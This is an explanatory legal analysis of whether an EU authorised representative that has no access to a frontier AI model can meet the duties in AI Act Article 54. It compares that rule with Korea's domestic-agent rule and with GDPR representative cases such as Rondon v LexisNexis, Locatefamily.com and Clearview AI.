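# Can a legal representative without access to the model carry frontier AI safety duties?

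## Representatives, frontier models and what it means to carry a duty

A legal representative is a person or firm that a company appoints, in writing, to deal with the authorities of a place where it does business but is not based. Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, finds that the EU requires one under its data protection law (the GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) for online services, and its rules on cybersecurity, data sharing and medical devices. Since August 2025, Article 54 of the AI Act has also required a company outside the EU to appoint an "authorised representative" before it places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market.

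The provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and sells it under its own name. The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The representative is an intermediary between the provider and the AI Office. It holds a mandate, the written appointment that sets out what it may and must do for the provider.

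The heaviest duties fall on providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents and cooperate with the regulator. Most of these frontier safety duties are technical. They require someone who can test the model, monitor how people use it and stop it if necessary, but the representative may be a law firm that has never had access to it.

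### Why states want someone local

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive* (2023) on legal representatives for electronic evidence in criminal cases explains most plainly what a legal representative is for. An online service needs no premises or staff in the countries where it has customers. Authorities therefore have trouble with three separate tasks: "serving, ensuring compliance with and enforcing their decisions".

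Serving a decision means delivering it in a legally valid form. If a company has no local address, an authority may have to go through another country's courts to do this. In August 2024, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice suspended X, formerly Twitter, which had about 40 million monthly users in the country, after the company refused to name a representative. Ortutay and Savarese (2024), in *Brazilian judge suspends Musk's X platform*, explained that Brazilian law requires foreign companies to have representation so that they can learn of cases against them. DW's *Brazilian judge orders suspension of Elon Musk's X* (2024) described the same requirement and added that the representative must be "qualified to take any requisite action". A representative may be able to receive a decision without being able to act on it, and much of the dispute about AI representatives concerns that difference.

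The authority also needs a contact who will answer its calls in a language it works in. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, wrote in its guidelines on the reach of the GDPR that an authority would contact the representative about any matter of the foreign company's compliance. Under the guidelines, the representative has to be able to "facilitate any informational or procedural exchange" between the authority and the company.

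The last purpose is to aid enforcement. The EDPB describes an intention to let authorities start proceedings through the representative, and even address fines to it. But the foreign company still owes the fine, because under the GDPR the representative does not become liable in its place. The aid is therefore mostly procedural: the authority can send the fine to the representative but has no assurance of collecting the money there.

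### A subsidiary, a law firm or a service company

Providers usually appoint a subsidiary in their own group, a law firm, or a company that specialises in representation. EU legislators seem to have had a subsidiary in mind as a suitable representative. Under recital 44 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a representative should have the "necessary powers and resources to cooperate" with authorities, and a subsidiary in the same group is given as an example of one that could meet this requirement. The recital's example of a representative that might not is one in bankruptcy or similar proceedings, which is a concern about solvency. The recital does not mention the representative's knowledge of the service.

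The EDPB lists law firms, consultancies and private companies among those who may serve as GDPR representatives under an ordinary service contract. One representative can act for several foreign companies at once.

Prighter, a company that provides representatives under several EU laws, publishes its offer to AI developers in *Authorised Representative for General Purpose AI Providers Under the EU AI Act*. The medium plan costs €2,040 a year and includes a contact point for the AI Office, unlimited requests from authorities, an automated compliance check, "incident reporting", and a service by which Prighter will "verify the existence of the technical documentation". At €300 an hour, the annual fee would pay for just under seven hours of a lawyer's time. The firm has such clients. Its founder, Mätzler, wrote *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*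 as a representative of general-purpose AI providers on 2 December 2026, a little over three months after the AI Office sent its first formal requests.

### Four things that "carrying a duty" can mean

When a lawyer says that a representative carries a duty, they can mean that it is the point of contact, knows the facts, has authority to act, or is liable if things go wrong. Any one of these can be true without the other three.

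A representative can serve as an address for the developer without access to the model. If a receptionist at a service company signs for a letter from the AI Office to a developer in Singapore, the developer has legally received it, provided the mandate makes the company an address for such letters. The receptionist does not know what the model can do, has no say over it, and will not be fined.

A third party can hold the relevant knowledge. An outside evaluator who has spent four weeks testing a model before its release may know more about its dangerous abilities than anyone in Brussels. But she does not decide whether the provider releases it, and regulators do not write to her when they want to reach the provider.

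Authority is permission to decide. The provider's on-call manager may have standing permission to order the model offline, and may give that order on a colleague's word without having read any test reports. A representative usually takes orders from the provider and has no power to give them. The EDPB says that a GDPR representative works under the company's "direct instruction" and for that reason should not also serve as its data protection officer, who must be free from instructions.

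It is troubling when a representative is liable for a duty without having the means to carry it out, as a case in Brazil illustrates. On 1 March 2016, Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America, because a court wanted data from WhatsApp, the messaging service Facebook owns. Fortune's *Facebook Exec Jailed in Brazil as Court Seeks WhatsApp Data* (2016) reported WhatsApp's reply that, because of how its service works, it did not have the information, and Facebook's statement that WhatsApp was operationally separate. On the companies' account, then, Dzodan was jailed over data that WhatsApp did not have, and he did not run WhatsApp. Access Now, a digital rights group, called it "excessive" to hold a company and its representatives liable for failing to provide information they do not possess. *Brazil Releases Jailed Facebook Executive* (Reisinger, 2016)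 reported his release the day after the arrest.

### Levels of access, and the off switch

"Knowing the facts" needs breaking down further, because there is a great deal to know about a model and several ways of knowing it. Model access is what someone can see of a model or do with it. From least to most:

1. Documents. The representative reads what the provider wrote. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access and warns that it varies a lot: a model card, which gives only high-level details, is much less informative than full documentation of training and testing.
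2. Queries. Someone puts questions to the model and studies the answers, which auditors call black-box access. Any paying customer can do a version of this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain why the customer's version is a poor test: the guardrails on the commercial product can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on the number of queries may leave too few results for sound statistics.
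3. Logs and internal test results. Logs record what users asked and what the model did. Internal test results are the provider's own findings, and they too come in degrees. At the thin end is a yes-or-no assurance, like the one OpenAI gave the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. At the thick end are the full reports, with transcripts of the attempts to make the model misbehave.
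4. Weights. These are the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone with full access to them (white-box access) can watch the model's internal states and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities.

The order is partly for convenience. Charnock and colleagues rightly keep access to the model and information about it on separate scales, since a person can have a lot of one and none of the other. A lawyer could hold every test transcript the provider ever produced without ever having used the model.

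Operational control is the technical power to change, restrict or shut down a model or the service that runs it. Being able to inspect a model does not give someone this power. An evaluator with white-box access might retrain a copy of the model and still have no means of stopping the one customers are using. The engineer who can stop it may never have read a test report. Operational control also differs from authority, because the manager on call can order a shutdown but may need that engineer to carry it out.

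A local subsidiary can lack all of this just as a law firm can. Suppose a developer has forty people in Dublin who sell subscriptions and look after customers. They have no reason to hold the weights or read the logs, and a careful security team would make sure that they don't. Dzodan was a senior employee of the group, responsible for a whole continent, and he still could not produce the messages. His case differs in one respect, because WhatsApp's encryption meant that headquarters could not read them either, whereas somebody at an AI developer's headquarters usually can read the logs and shut the model down. Belonging to the group makes it easier for a subsidiary's staff to reach the right engineer, but it doesn't give them that engineer's access.

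### The case of P and R

A hypothetical company, P, can illustrate these tasks. P is based outside the EU, and its model is above the systemic-risk threshold. It sells hosted access, so customers send requests over the internet to P's servers, which run the model, and the weights never leave P. P can therefore still restrict the model for everyone. If P had released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it could not restrict the copies other people had downloaded.

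R, a firm of four lawyers in Brussels, is P's representative. It has a signed mandate, a folder of documents from P, and the e-mail address of one person at P. It could buy a subscription and see what any customer sees. It has no logs, no weights, no way to switch anything off, and no test results except those that P chose to describe in the folder. R can certainly receive correspondence for P, but it relies on the folder for its information and has no authority within P.

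The question is whether R can properly do each task the law gives it with only the folder and the e-mail address, or whether the task needs information or power that only P has. R does a task properly if the regulator ends up with what the duty is meant to produce, such as a true answer or a model that has actually stopped running.

One answer is that R needs nothing more, because its job is to make P reachable, and P should carry the safety duties because it built and runs the model. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, states the general principle that the more control an actor has over an AI's design or functioning, the greater its responsibility for preventing harm. The AI Office can evaluate models itself and has little need for a second assessment from a representative staffed by four lawyers. There is also a security argument against giving R access. Charnock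 and colleagues warn that people with deeper access can leak secrets or work out parts of a model's design, and that evaluators who serve several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A service company that represents five rival developers would be in that position.

The other answer is that a representative who knows nothing gives false assurance. The AI Act defines the authorised representative as someone with a mandate to "perform and carry out on its behalf the obligations and procedures" of the Act, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 22 Authorised representatives of providers of high-risk AI systems*. That sounds like a substantive role, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) advises that it goes "beyond simply acting as a mailbox". Friedl notes that checking a provider's compliance can demand access to a wide range of internal documents. Professional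 auditing would require still more, since *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the verification of a developer's safety claims as work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The check that Prighter's plan lists for the documentation is that it exists, yet the plan comes with a compliance certificate and a badge for the customer's website, which may well lead visitors to assume that somebody has examined the model.

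The rules for a provider's own staff also give this side some support. Providers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show compliance. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, the Code requires providers to give staff, money, information and computing resources to the people inside the company who are responsible for managing systemic risk. R is not one of them, so the rule does not protect R. But if insiders need all that to manage the risk, it is hard to see how an outsider could vouch for their work from documents alone.

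The practical difference between the two answers depends mostly on P. If P replies to R truthfully within the hour, R's ignorance causes a delay of at most an hour. If P is slow, silent or wrong about its own model, R has no way to find out the truth, and neither does anyone who relies on R.

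## What the AI Act and Korea's AI law ask of a representative

Article 54 of the AI Act requires R to verify that P has met every obligation the Act places on P as a model provider, and to stop representing P if R has reason to think P has not. The article is much less specific about what P must let R see.

### Article 54, paragraph by paragraph

Under the first paragraph, P must appoint R by written mandate before it places the model on the EU market, and R must be established in the EU. The Act sets no minimum interval, so P could sign the mandate on Monday and launch on Tuesday. R does have a choice, though. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces the Act's definition of a representative as someone who has "received and accepted" a mandate. P cannot lawfully launch until somebody accepts, so R will probably never be in a better position to ask for documents than in the days before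 it signs. (P can of course take its business to a firm that asks for less.)

The second paragraph obliges P to "enable" R to perform its tasks. This is the nearest thing R has to a right of access, and it is one sentence long, with no mention of test results, logs or the model itself. EU legislators have been more specific elsewhere. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). One amendment, to Article 25, concerns a company that turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must normally tell that company about known failure modes and give it "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The Omnibus did not amend Article 54. (A recital does cite Article 54(2), but as the rule on codes of practice, which looks like a slip for Article 55(2).)

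A lawyer for R could still argue that "enable" covers whatever the tasks require, including access to the model if documents are not enough. A lawyer for P would reply that legislators write "technical access" when they intend to require it, as in Article 25. Both arguments are reasonable, so R would be wise to settle in the mandate whether it gets access to the model.

The third paragraph lists the four tasks that every mandate must cover. The representative must also give the AI Office a copy of the mandate on request.

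- R verifies that P has drawn up the technical documentation and has fulfilled all its obligations under Article 53 and, for a model with systemic risk, Article 55. This is a duty to know the facts. R can check that the documentation exists by opening the folder. To check the rest, it would need to know whether P really ran the tests it describes and whether its security works.
- R keeps a copy of the technical documentation, and P's contact details, available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market. For this R only has to be a point of contact with a reliable filing system. The task could still turn out to be valuable, since ten years is longer than many AI companies have existed, and R's copy may outlive P.
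- R provides the AI Office, on a reasoned request, with all the information needed to demonstrate compliance. R is the point of contact here, but it also needs the facts, and whatever is missing from the folder has to come from P.
- R cooperates with the AI Office and national authorities in any action they take over the model, including when another company has built the model into its own product. Cooperation might mean no more than forwarding a letter. If it means getting the model restricted, R would need authority to act, and Article 54 gives it none over P.

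The fourth paragraph requires the mandate to let authorities address R "in addition to or instead of" P on all questions of compliance. R doesn't need access to the model for that. But if the AI Office writes only to R on a Friday evening and R doesn't forward the letter until Monday, P can't start responding until then.

The fifth paragraph contains the one decision R makes for itself. R must end the mandate if it considers, or "has reason to consider", that P is acting contrary to its obligations, and must immediately tell the AI Office that it has done so and why. This gives R authority only over its own involvement, since ending the mandate does not stop P's model. The words "has reason to consider" also make it harder for R to defend itself by saying that it never read the documents. When R should resign depends on the evidence, so that question belongs with the checking of documents.

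The last paragraph exempts providers of free and open-source models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model presents systemic risk. So P would still need a representative if it released its model on those terms. Friedl states the exemption but omits this limit.

### The duties that stay with the provider

The obligations that R verifies remain P's own. Providers of general-purpose models have five duties, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, though the first two do not apply to the open-source models that Article 54 exempts:

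- write technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and keep it up to date;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training;
- cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires P to reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). According to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, these duties apply "in addition to the obligations listed in Articles 53 and 54". P itself must therefore appoint R and enable it to work, as well as test and secure the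 model.

P can pay R to do more than the four tasks, which Friedl notes are a minimum. For example, the mandate could also have R draft the copyright policy or send incident reports to the AI Office, though P would still owe those duties. R must perform whatever tasks the mandate specifies, and P must enable it to do so, so each added task gives R more work but also entitles it to more information from P. If R agrees to "incident reporting" without asking how it will hear of incidents, it takes on the work without using its right to the information it needs.

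R's copy of the documentation can also go out of date. P has to keep its documentation current and R has to keep a copy, but Article 54 does not specify how often P must send a new one. If P changes its safeguards in October and R's copy dates from June, R could send the AI Office a complete description of a version of the model that P no longer sells.

### How the rule for high-risk systems differs

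The European Commission's *Article 22* separately covers representatives for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Friedl calls the two sets of duties "largely identical". They do share the same structure, but their differences matter a good deal to a representative without access to the model.

The representative for a high-risk system has less to verify than R, which represents the provider of the most capable models, and can get more outside help. It checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and a declaration of conformity, and has carried out "an appropriate conformity assessment procedure". That procedure assesses the system itself. In some cases an independent testing body conducts it, and the representative can then ask for the certificate. R has to verify that P has fulfilled its obligations, and the Act provides no certificate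 for general-purpose models that could establish this.

Article 22 expressly covers more information than Article 54. It requires the high-risk representative to be able to provide access to the system's automatically generated logs, as far as the provider controls them. Article 54 does not mention logs, so R would have to argue that they fall under "all the information and documentation" needed to demonstrate compliance.

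Under Article 22, the representative must cooperate with authorities "in particular to reduce and mitigate the risks" of the system. Article 54 also requires cooperation but omits those words, which is odd because the models it covers include those with the most severe risks. The representative for a high-risk system must also register the system in an EU database, or check certain details if the provider registers it. R has no equivalent task.

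For now the comparison is mostly theoretical. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk chapter, including Article 22, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the text of Articles 22, 53, 54 or 55.

### Who can be fined

R has duties directly under the AI Act as well as under its contract with P. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, lists representatives of foreign providers among those to whom the Act applies. One would expect R to be fined for ignoring its duties.

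The AI Act apparently does not allow fines against the representative of a general-purpose model's provider. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the two provisions on fines in their July 2026 wording. Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching listed duties, which include "obligations of authorised representatives pursuant to Article 22" but not Article 54. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, names only "providers" as parties the Commission can fine. Friedl warns that representatives may themselves face fines under Article 99(4), which is correct for high-risk systems but, on the text, does not apply to R.

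Leaving Article 54 out of the list in Article 99(4) could have been a drafting oversight in 2024, but legislators did not correct it in the Omnibus, even though they added a new item to the same list.

Some risk remains for R at national level. Article 99(1) tells member states to set penalties for "any infringement" by operators, and Friedl points out that representatives count as operators. A state could try to use this against R, but the Commission's exclusive competence over general-purpose models, which the Omnibus reaffirms, would be an obstacle. Article 99(5) looks more dangerous because it penalises incorrect or misleading information given to national authorities on request, and it isn't limited to providers. R could therefore be fined for sending a false document to an authority in Berlin, whereas only P could be fined under Article 101 if R sent the same document to the AI Office.

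Even then the fine would be small, because the Act caps each fine for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. If R turned over €1 million a year, the maximum under Article 99(5) would be 1% of that, or €10,000.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, which would include a chatbot that P runs on P's model. The AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, order access to such a system, and impose fines for breaches of any applicable provision of the Act. These powers apply to providers and to deployers in the same group. Representatives are mentioned only for their location. When the AI Office requests information, it sends a copy of the request to the authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is situated.

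P has far more to lose. Article 101 covers any infringement of the "relevant provisions", which on a natural reading includes failing to appoint R or to enable it to do its job. Friedl adds that authorities can restrict or prohibit the model if P fails to appoint a representative. If R asks for the evaluation reports and P refuses, P risks a fine of 3% of its turnover. R can use that risk as leverage if it is willing to threaten its own client.

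R's incentives mostly weigh against resigning. If it resigns, it loses the fee. If it stays on when it should have resigned, Article 101 does not apply to it. Examining P's documents closely takes time and may give R the "reason to consider" that obliges it to resign. Protecting its reputation gives R some reason to examine them and resign when it should, particularly if it is a service company with several AI clients that deals with the same AI Office officials every month. A four-lawyer firm with one AI client has less of a reputation to protect.

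The EU has a better case for fining R when R fails at something within its own power than when P breaks the rules. R can keep the file, forward letters and tell the AI Office that it has resigned using only basic record-keeping and e-mail. Fining R whenever P breaks the rules would repeat the mistake of the Dzodan arrest, where the police held a man over data he could not produce.

### Korea's domestic agent

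South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a similar figure called a domestic agent or domestic representative. Yi Su-gyeong (2026), a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* ("What is the role of the domestic agent?") that Korea took the device over from its telecommunications and privacy laws. Article 36 requires an agent from any AI company with no address or office in Korea that meets at least one of four conditions. The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide:

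- total revenue in the previous year of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million);
- revenue from AI services in the previous year of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million);
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine for disobeying a suspension or corrective order from the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the law.

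The first three conditions measure commercial size. A small laboratory with an extremely capable model and few customers would not need an agent in Korea, but it would need a representative in the EU before its first sale. Under the last condition, the ministry gains a local contact only after the company has ignored it.

The agent has three tasks. It submits the results of the safety measures that the law requires for the largest models. It asks the ministry to confirm whether a product counts as "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring and loan decisions. It also helps the company carry out the safety measures for high-impact AI, which includes checking that the relevant documents are current and accurate. Yi concludes from the document check that the agent's role goes beyond receiving mail.

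That is fair for high-impact AI. For frontier models, the Korean agent has a lighter job than R, because it hands over the provider's safety results and has no stated duty to verify them. Its three tasks also don't include resigning and reporting a client that breaks the law. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Korean law, describes the representative as there to "liaise with the government", which seems about right for this part of the role.

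Fewer models also fall into the Korean safety tier. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the tier starts at 10^26 floating-point operations of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold. The model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely. Before the law took effect, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad met the compute standard, though the government expected some to do so soon. Suppose P trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations. EU law would presume that the model carries systemic risk. P might still need an agent in Korea because of its revenue, but the agent would have no frontier safety results to submit.

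Korea's law is clearer than the EU's about who answers for the agent's mistakes. Under Article 36(3), if the agent breaks the law in performing its tasks, the breach is treated as the company's own. If the agent submits last year's risk assessment by mistake, for example, the company cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the agent, so it has a reason to choose a competent one and keep it informed. Article 54 of the AI Act has no equivalent provision. P would probably still answer for R's mistakes if R spoke on P's behalf, but Article 101 requires the Commission to find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", and P could contest that if the error was entirely R's.

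The penalty for failing to appoint an agent is small. The Act allows up to 30 million won, and Yi reports that the enforcement decree sets a flat 20 million, about $13,000, whether it is the first violation or the third. For a company at the 1-trillion-won threshold, that is 0.002% of annual revenue. Shin & Kim describe a grace period of at least a year, lasting until 22 January 2027 at the earliest, during which the ministry will investigate or fine only in exceptional cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending local operations requirement in AI Basic Act* records a bill of 12 May 2026, listed as under deliberation, that would change the articles on agents and fines.

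AI developers can also need a Korean representative for reasons unrelated to model safety. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026) reports that the country's Fair Trade Commission expects OpenAI and other large platforms to appoint one by 21 January under a consumer protection law. That representative will handle consumer disputes and the commission's inquiries. Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025) regulates research as well as the provision and use of AI systems, so a foreign developer selling there should check its duties rather than assume that an EU mandate covers them.

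### Known appointments, and when a provider with an EU subsidiary needs one

Korean law requires the company to report its agent's name, address, telephone number and e-mail address to the ministry and publish them on a website. As of 7 August 2026, only Anthropic had reported an agent, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026) in the news report *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*. Its headline adds that the government would meet foreign AI companies before the end of the year. The ministry already had working-level channels to these companies, so officials could reach them without a formal agent. This suggests that a point of contact, which any law firm can provide, was not what the ministry lacked most.

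The AI Act requires less disclosure of appointments by comparison. Under Article 54, the representative must show its mandate to the AI Office on request, but neither the representative nor the provider has to publish it. The article does not oblige Mätzler of Prighter, or the AI providers he represents, to reveal who those providers are. A European customer, or a researcher who has found a dangerous flaw in a model, may be unable to look up the representative's name.

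It is also hard to tell from outside which providers need a representative. The duty applies to "providers established in third countries", and Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* inserts the definition of a provider, which begins with "a natural or legal person", into that sentence. On that wording, the duty depends on which company places the model on the market under its own name. If P, the foreign parent, does so, P needs a representative even if it has a subsidiary in Dublin, though it can give the mandate to that subsidiary. If the Dublin company has the model developed and places it on the market under its own name, the provider is already in the EU and Article 54 does not apply.

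P might object that an office in Dublin makes the whole group "established" in the EU. The Omnibus makes that harder to defend. Its new rules on the AI Office's powers distinguish between "the same provider" and "providers forming part of the same undertaking", so companies in one group can evidently be separate providers.

The choice of company affects liability more than access to the model. If a Dublin company is itself the provider, it owes the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and can be fined under Article 101. If it only holds a mandate, it is in R's position and cannot be fined under that article. Its forty salespeople may know equally little about the model in either case.

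## How representatives have worked under data protection law

Companies outside the EU have had to appoint representatives under the GDPR since May 2018, so representatives have a much longer record under data protection law than under the AI Act. Article 27 of the GDPR, quoted in Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*, lets authorities and members of the public address the representative "in addition to or instead of" the company. Article 54 of the AI Act uses the same phrase, so courts' and regulators' readings of Article 27 are some guide to Article 54.

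### What the GDPR asks of a representative

Article 27 applies mainly to "controllers", the companies that decide why and how to use personal data. A controller with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. Public bodies are exempt, and so are companies that use personal data only occasionally and with little risk to anyone. The controller must name its representative to the people whose data it uses, normally in its privacy notice. The AI Act does not require P to publish R's name.

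The article does not make clear who pays if the company breaks the law. Recital 80 addresses this confusingly. (A recital is an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties itself.) The text in activeMind.legal's *Recital 80* first says that appointing a representative does not affect the company's own liability. Its last sentence adds that if the company fails to comply, the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings". Taken literally, that would let a regulator pursue a four-lawyer firm for any breach by its client.

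The EDPB at first seemed to accept the literal reading. Mishcon de Reya's *No direct liability for EU representatives under GDPR says EDPB* describes representatives trying to negotiate "hefty indemnities", promises by the client to cover their losses. In November 2019 the EDPB made what Mishcon de Reya call "a notable about-turn" when it adopted the final version of its Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial reach of the GDPR. This version limits a representative's direct liability to its own duties to keep a record of how the company uses personal data and to give the authority information when ordered to.

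Under the guidelines, the company is responsible for the record's content and must keep the representative supplied with accurate, up-to-date information. The representative must be able to produce the record when an authority asks. Article 54 of the AI Act has no such rule on updates. Under the GDPR, each party can also mostly perform its duty, and the representative can store a record and hand it over without access to the company's databases.

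The representative needs the company to send it the record of processing activities. If the company never does, the representative lacks a record it is directly liable for keeping. A sensible representative would ask to see the record before signing the mandate.

The GDPR guidelines do not require a representative to check that the record of processing activities is accurate. Article 54 of the AI Act requires the representative of an AI model provider to verify that the provider has met its obligations. This is a harder task, and the GDPR provides no worked example of how to do it.

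### Rondon v LexisNexis

The fullest judicial treatment of a representative's liability came from a dispute over the profile of Baldo Sansó Rondón, a businessman living in Italy, in a database owned by World Compliance Inc, a US company. Businesses use the database to help them comply with laws against money laundering and terrorism financing. Bindmans' *Case comment* (2021) explains that people with such profiles may have their bank accounts closed without being told why, and then struggle to open new ones.

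In August 2020 Rondón sued World Compliance's representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK. He asked the High Court of England and Wales to order LexisNexis to erase his data or have it erased, notify everyone who had received the profile, and pay him compensation.

LexisNexis replied that Rondón had sued the wrong company. It argued that a representative is there "to be addressed", in the words of Article 27, and acts only as a conduit to the company abroad. Rondón argued that the role must go further because the article says its purpose is "ensuring compliance" with the GDPR. Relying on the last sentence of Recital 80, he argued that the representative is the foreign company's local embodiment and is liable alongside it.

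Mrs Justice Collins Rice struck out the claim on 28 May 2021, but she didn't accept LexisNexis's modest description of its own role, finding that a representative has a "considerably fuller role than a mere postbox". Wiggin reports that she thought the importance of the record-keeping duty was "hard to overstate", because it gives the regulator a local custodian of the full record of what the foreign company does with personal data. The representative can also use that record to help people who want to know what the company holds on them.

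The judge rejected liability in large part because representatives do not control how data is used. Courts and regulators have wide powers over controllers because controllers decide, day to day, how and why to use the data. She saw no sign in the GDPR that representatives were meant to handle the data themselves, or to have contractual powers to compel the company to do anything. They could not simply take the company's place when a court ordered a remedy such as erasure.

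She also thought that if legislators had wanted to make representatives liable for everything a foreign company did, they would have said so in the articles. Such a large change could not be "blown in by the interpretative sidewind" of one sentence in a recital.

The judge gave Rondón permission to appeal, but according to Global Data Review's *LexisNexis Article 27 liability case settles*, the parties settled out of court before the January appeal date. The ruling is therefore a single first-instance judgment and does not bind courts in the EU. But it is consistent with the EDPB's final guidelines, which the judge considered in detail, and her argument about control seems right.

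That argument applies equally to AI. If a court ordered R to restrict P's model, R could only ask P to do so. But *Rondon* would give R little protection if R failed at its own tasks. The judge distinguished the company's duties from those that the law places directly on the representative, and Article 54 places more of these direct duties on R than the GDPR places on its representatives.

The case also showed that a representative is of limited use to the public. Rondón could write to World Compliance's local representative, but he could not get his remedy from it. Bindmans point out that people in his position may now need a court's permission to serve a claim on the company abroad, which adds cost and delay.

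### Companies that appointed nobody

Locatefamily.com publishes people's addresses and telephone numbers so that lost friends and relatives can find them. It held the details of about 700,000 Dutch residents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Locatefamily.com fined EUR 525,000 for failure to appoint an EU representative* (2021). By July 2019 several European authorities had received complaints about it. When the Dutch authority questioned it, Locatefamily.com replied that it was not in the EU, had no representative there and did not offer goods or services there. The authority found that it did offer goods or services there, and on 10 December 2020 fined it €525,000 for having no representative.

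According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021), people often did not know that Locatefamily.com had published their details, and they had trouble getting them deleted without a representative to contact.

The authority added a penalty of €20,000 for every two weeks the site remained without a representative, up to €120,000. *Locatefamily.com sees GDPR fine increased over refusal to pay* (Kroet, January 2022) reported that the total had risen to €645,000. That equals the original fine plus the maximum penalty, so the penalty had presumably reached its cap, which takes only twelve weeks. After that, the site faced no further penalty for continuing to refuse. It had not paid, and it still would not say where it operated from. The authority thought it might be in Canada, based on its web host.

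Clearview AI is a much larger case. The company, based in New York, has collected billions of photographs from the internet and sells facial recognition to police forces. European authorities fined it repeatedly:

- Italy's authority fined it €20 million on 10 February 2022 and ordered it to designate a representative, as set out in the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022).
- Greece's authority fined it another €20 million on 13 July 2022. The EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022) lists Article 27 among the breaches.
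- France's authority fined it €20 million in October 2022. Willkie's *France imposes overdue GDPR penalty payment of €5.2 million upon Clearview AI* (2023) covers the further sum that followed in May 2023.
- The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024 and, as Fortune (2024) reported, threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued.

These sums come to €95.7 million, or just over €100 million with the threatened Dutch penalty. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia, reported that Clearview had paid nothing by April 2025. Clearview maintained that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

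Greece could not deliver its decision fining Clearview. The data protection authority sent it to the foreign ministry, which forwarded it to the consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address. Solomon quotes a consular document from September 2024, more than two years after the fine: "no representative showed up to receive it". Italy also tried to deliver its decision through its consulate, and by April 2025 a member of its data protection authority was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify the company officially, as Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025) reported.

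The missing representative is not the main reason the fines are unpaid, although Solomon calls it "a key enforcement roadblock". A representative in Athens could have signed for the decision in 2022 and saved two years of diplomatic post, but it would not have owed the €20 million. The Greek authority said it could not collect because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. There was nothing to seize, and no treaty under which a US court would enforce the fine. The Dutch fine has the same problem. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Clearview can no longer appeal it because it did not object to the decision, but the fine still has to be collected.

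Collection is slow even from companies with large European offices. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's data protection authority has levied about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than 0.5%. Irish fines become payable only once a court confirms them. But Google and Meta have offices, revenue and bank accounts in Ireland, so the authority has assets to collect from when the litigation ends.

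Authorities and campaigners have looked for other ways to press Clearview. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview's product, and investigated whether the company's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which it said could lead to jail for executives (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025).

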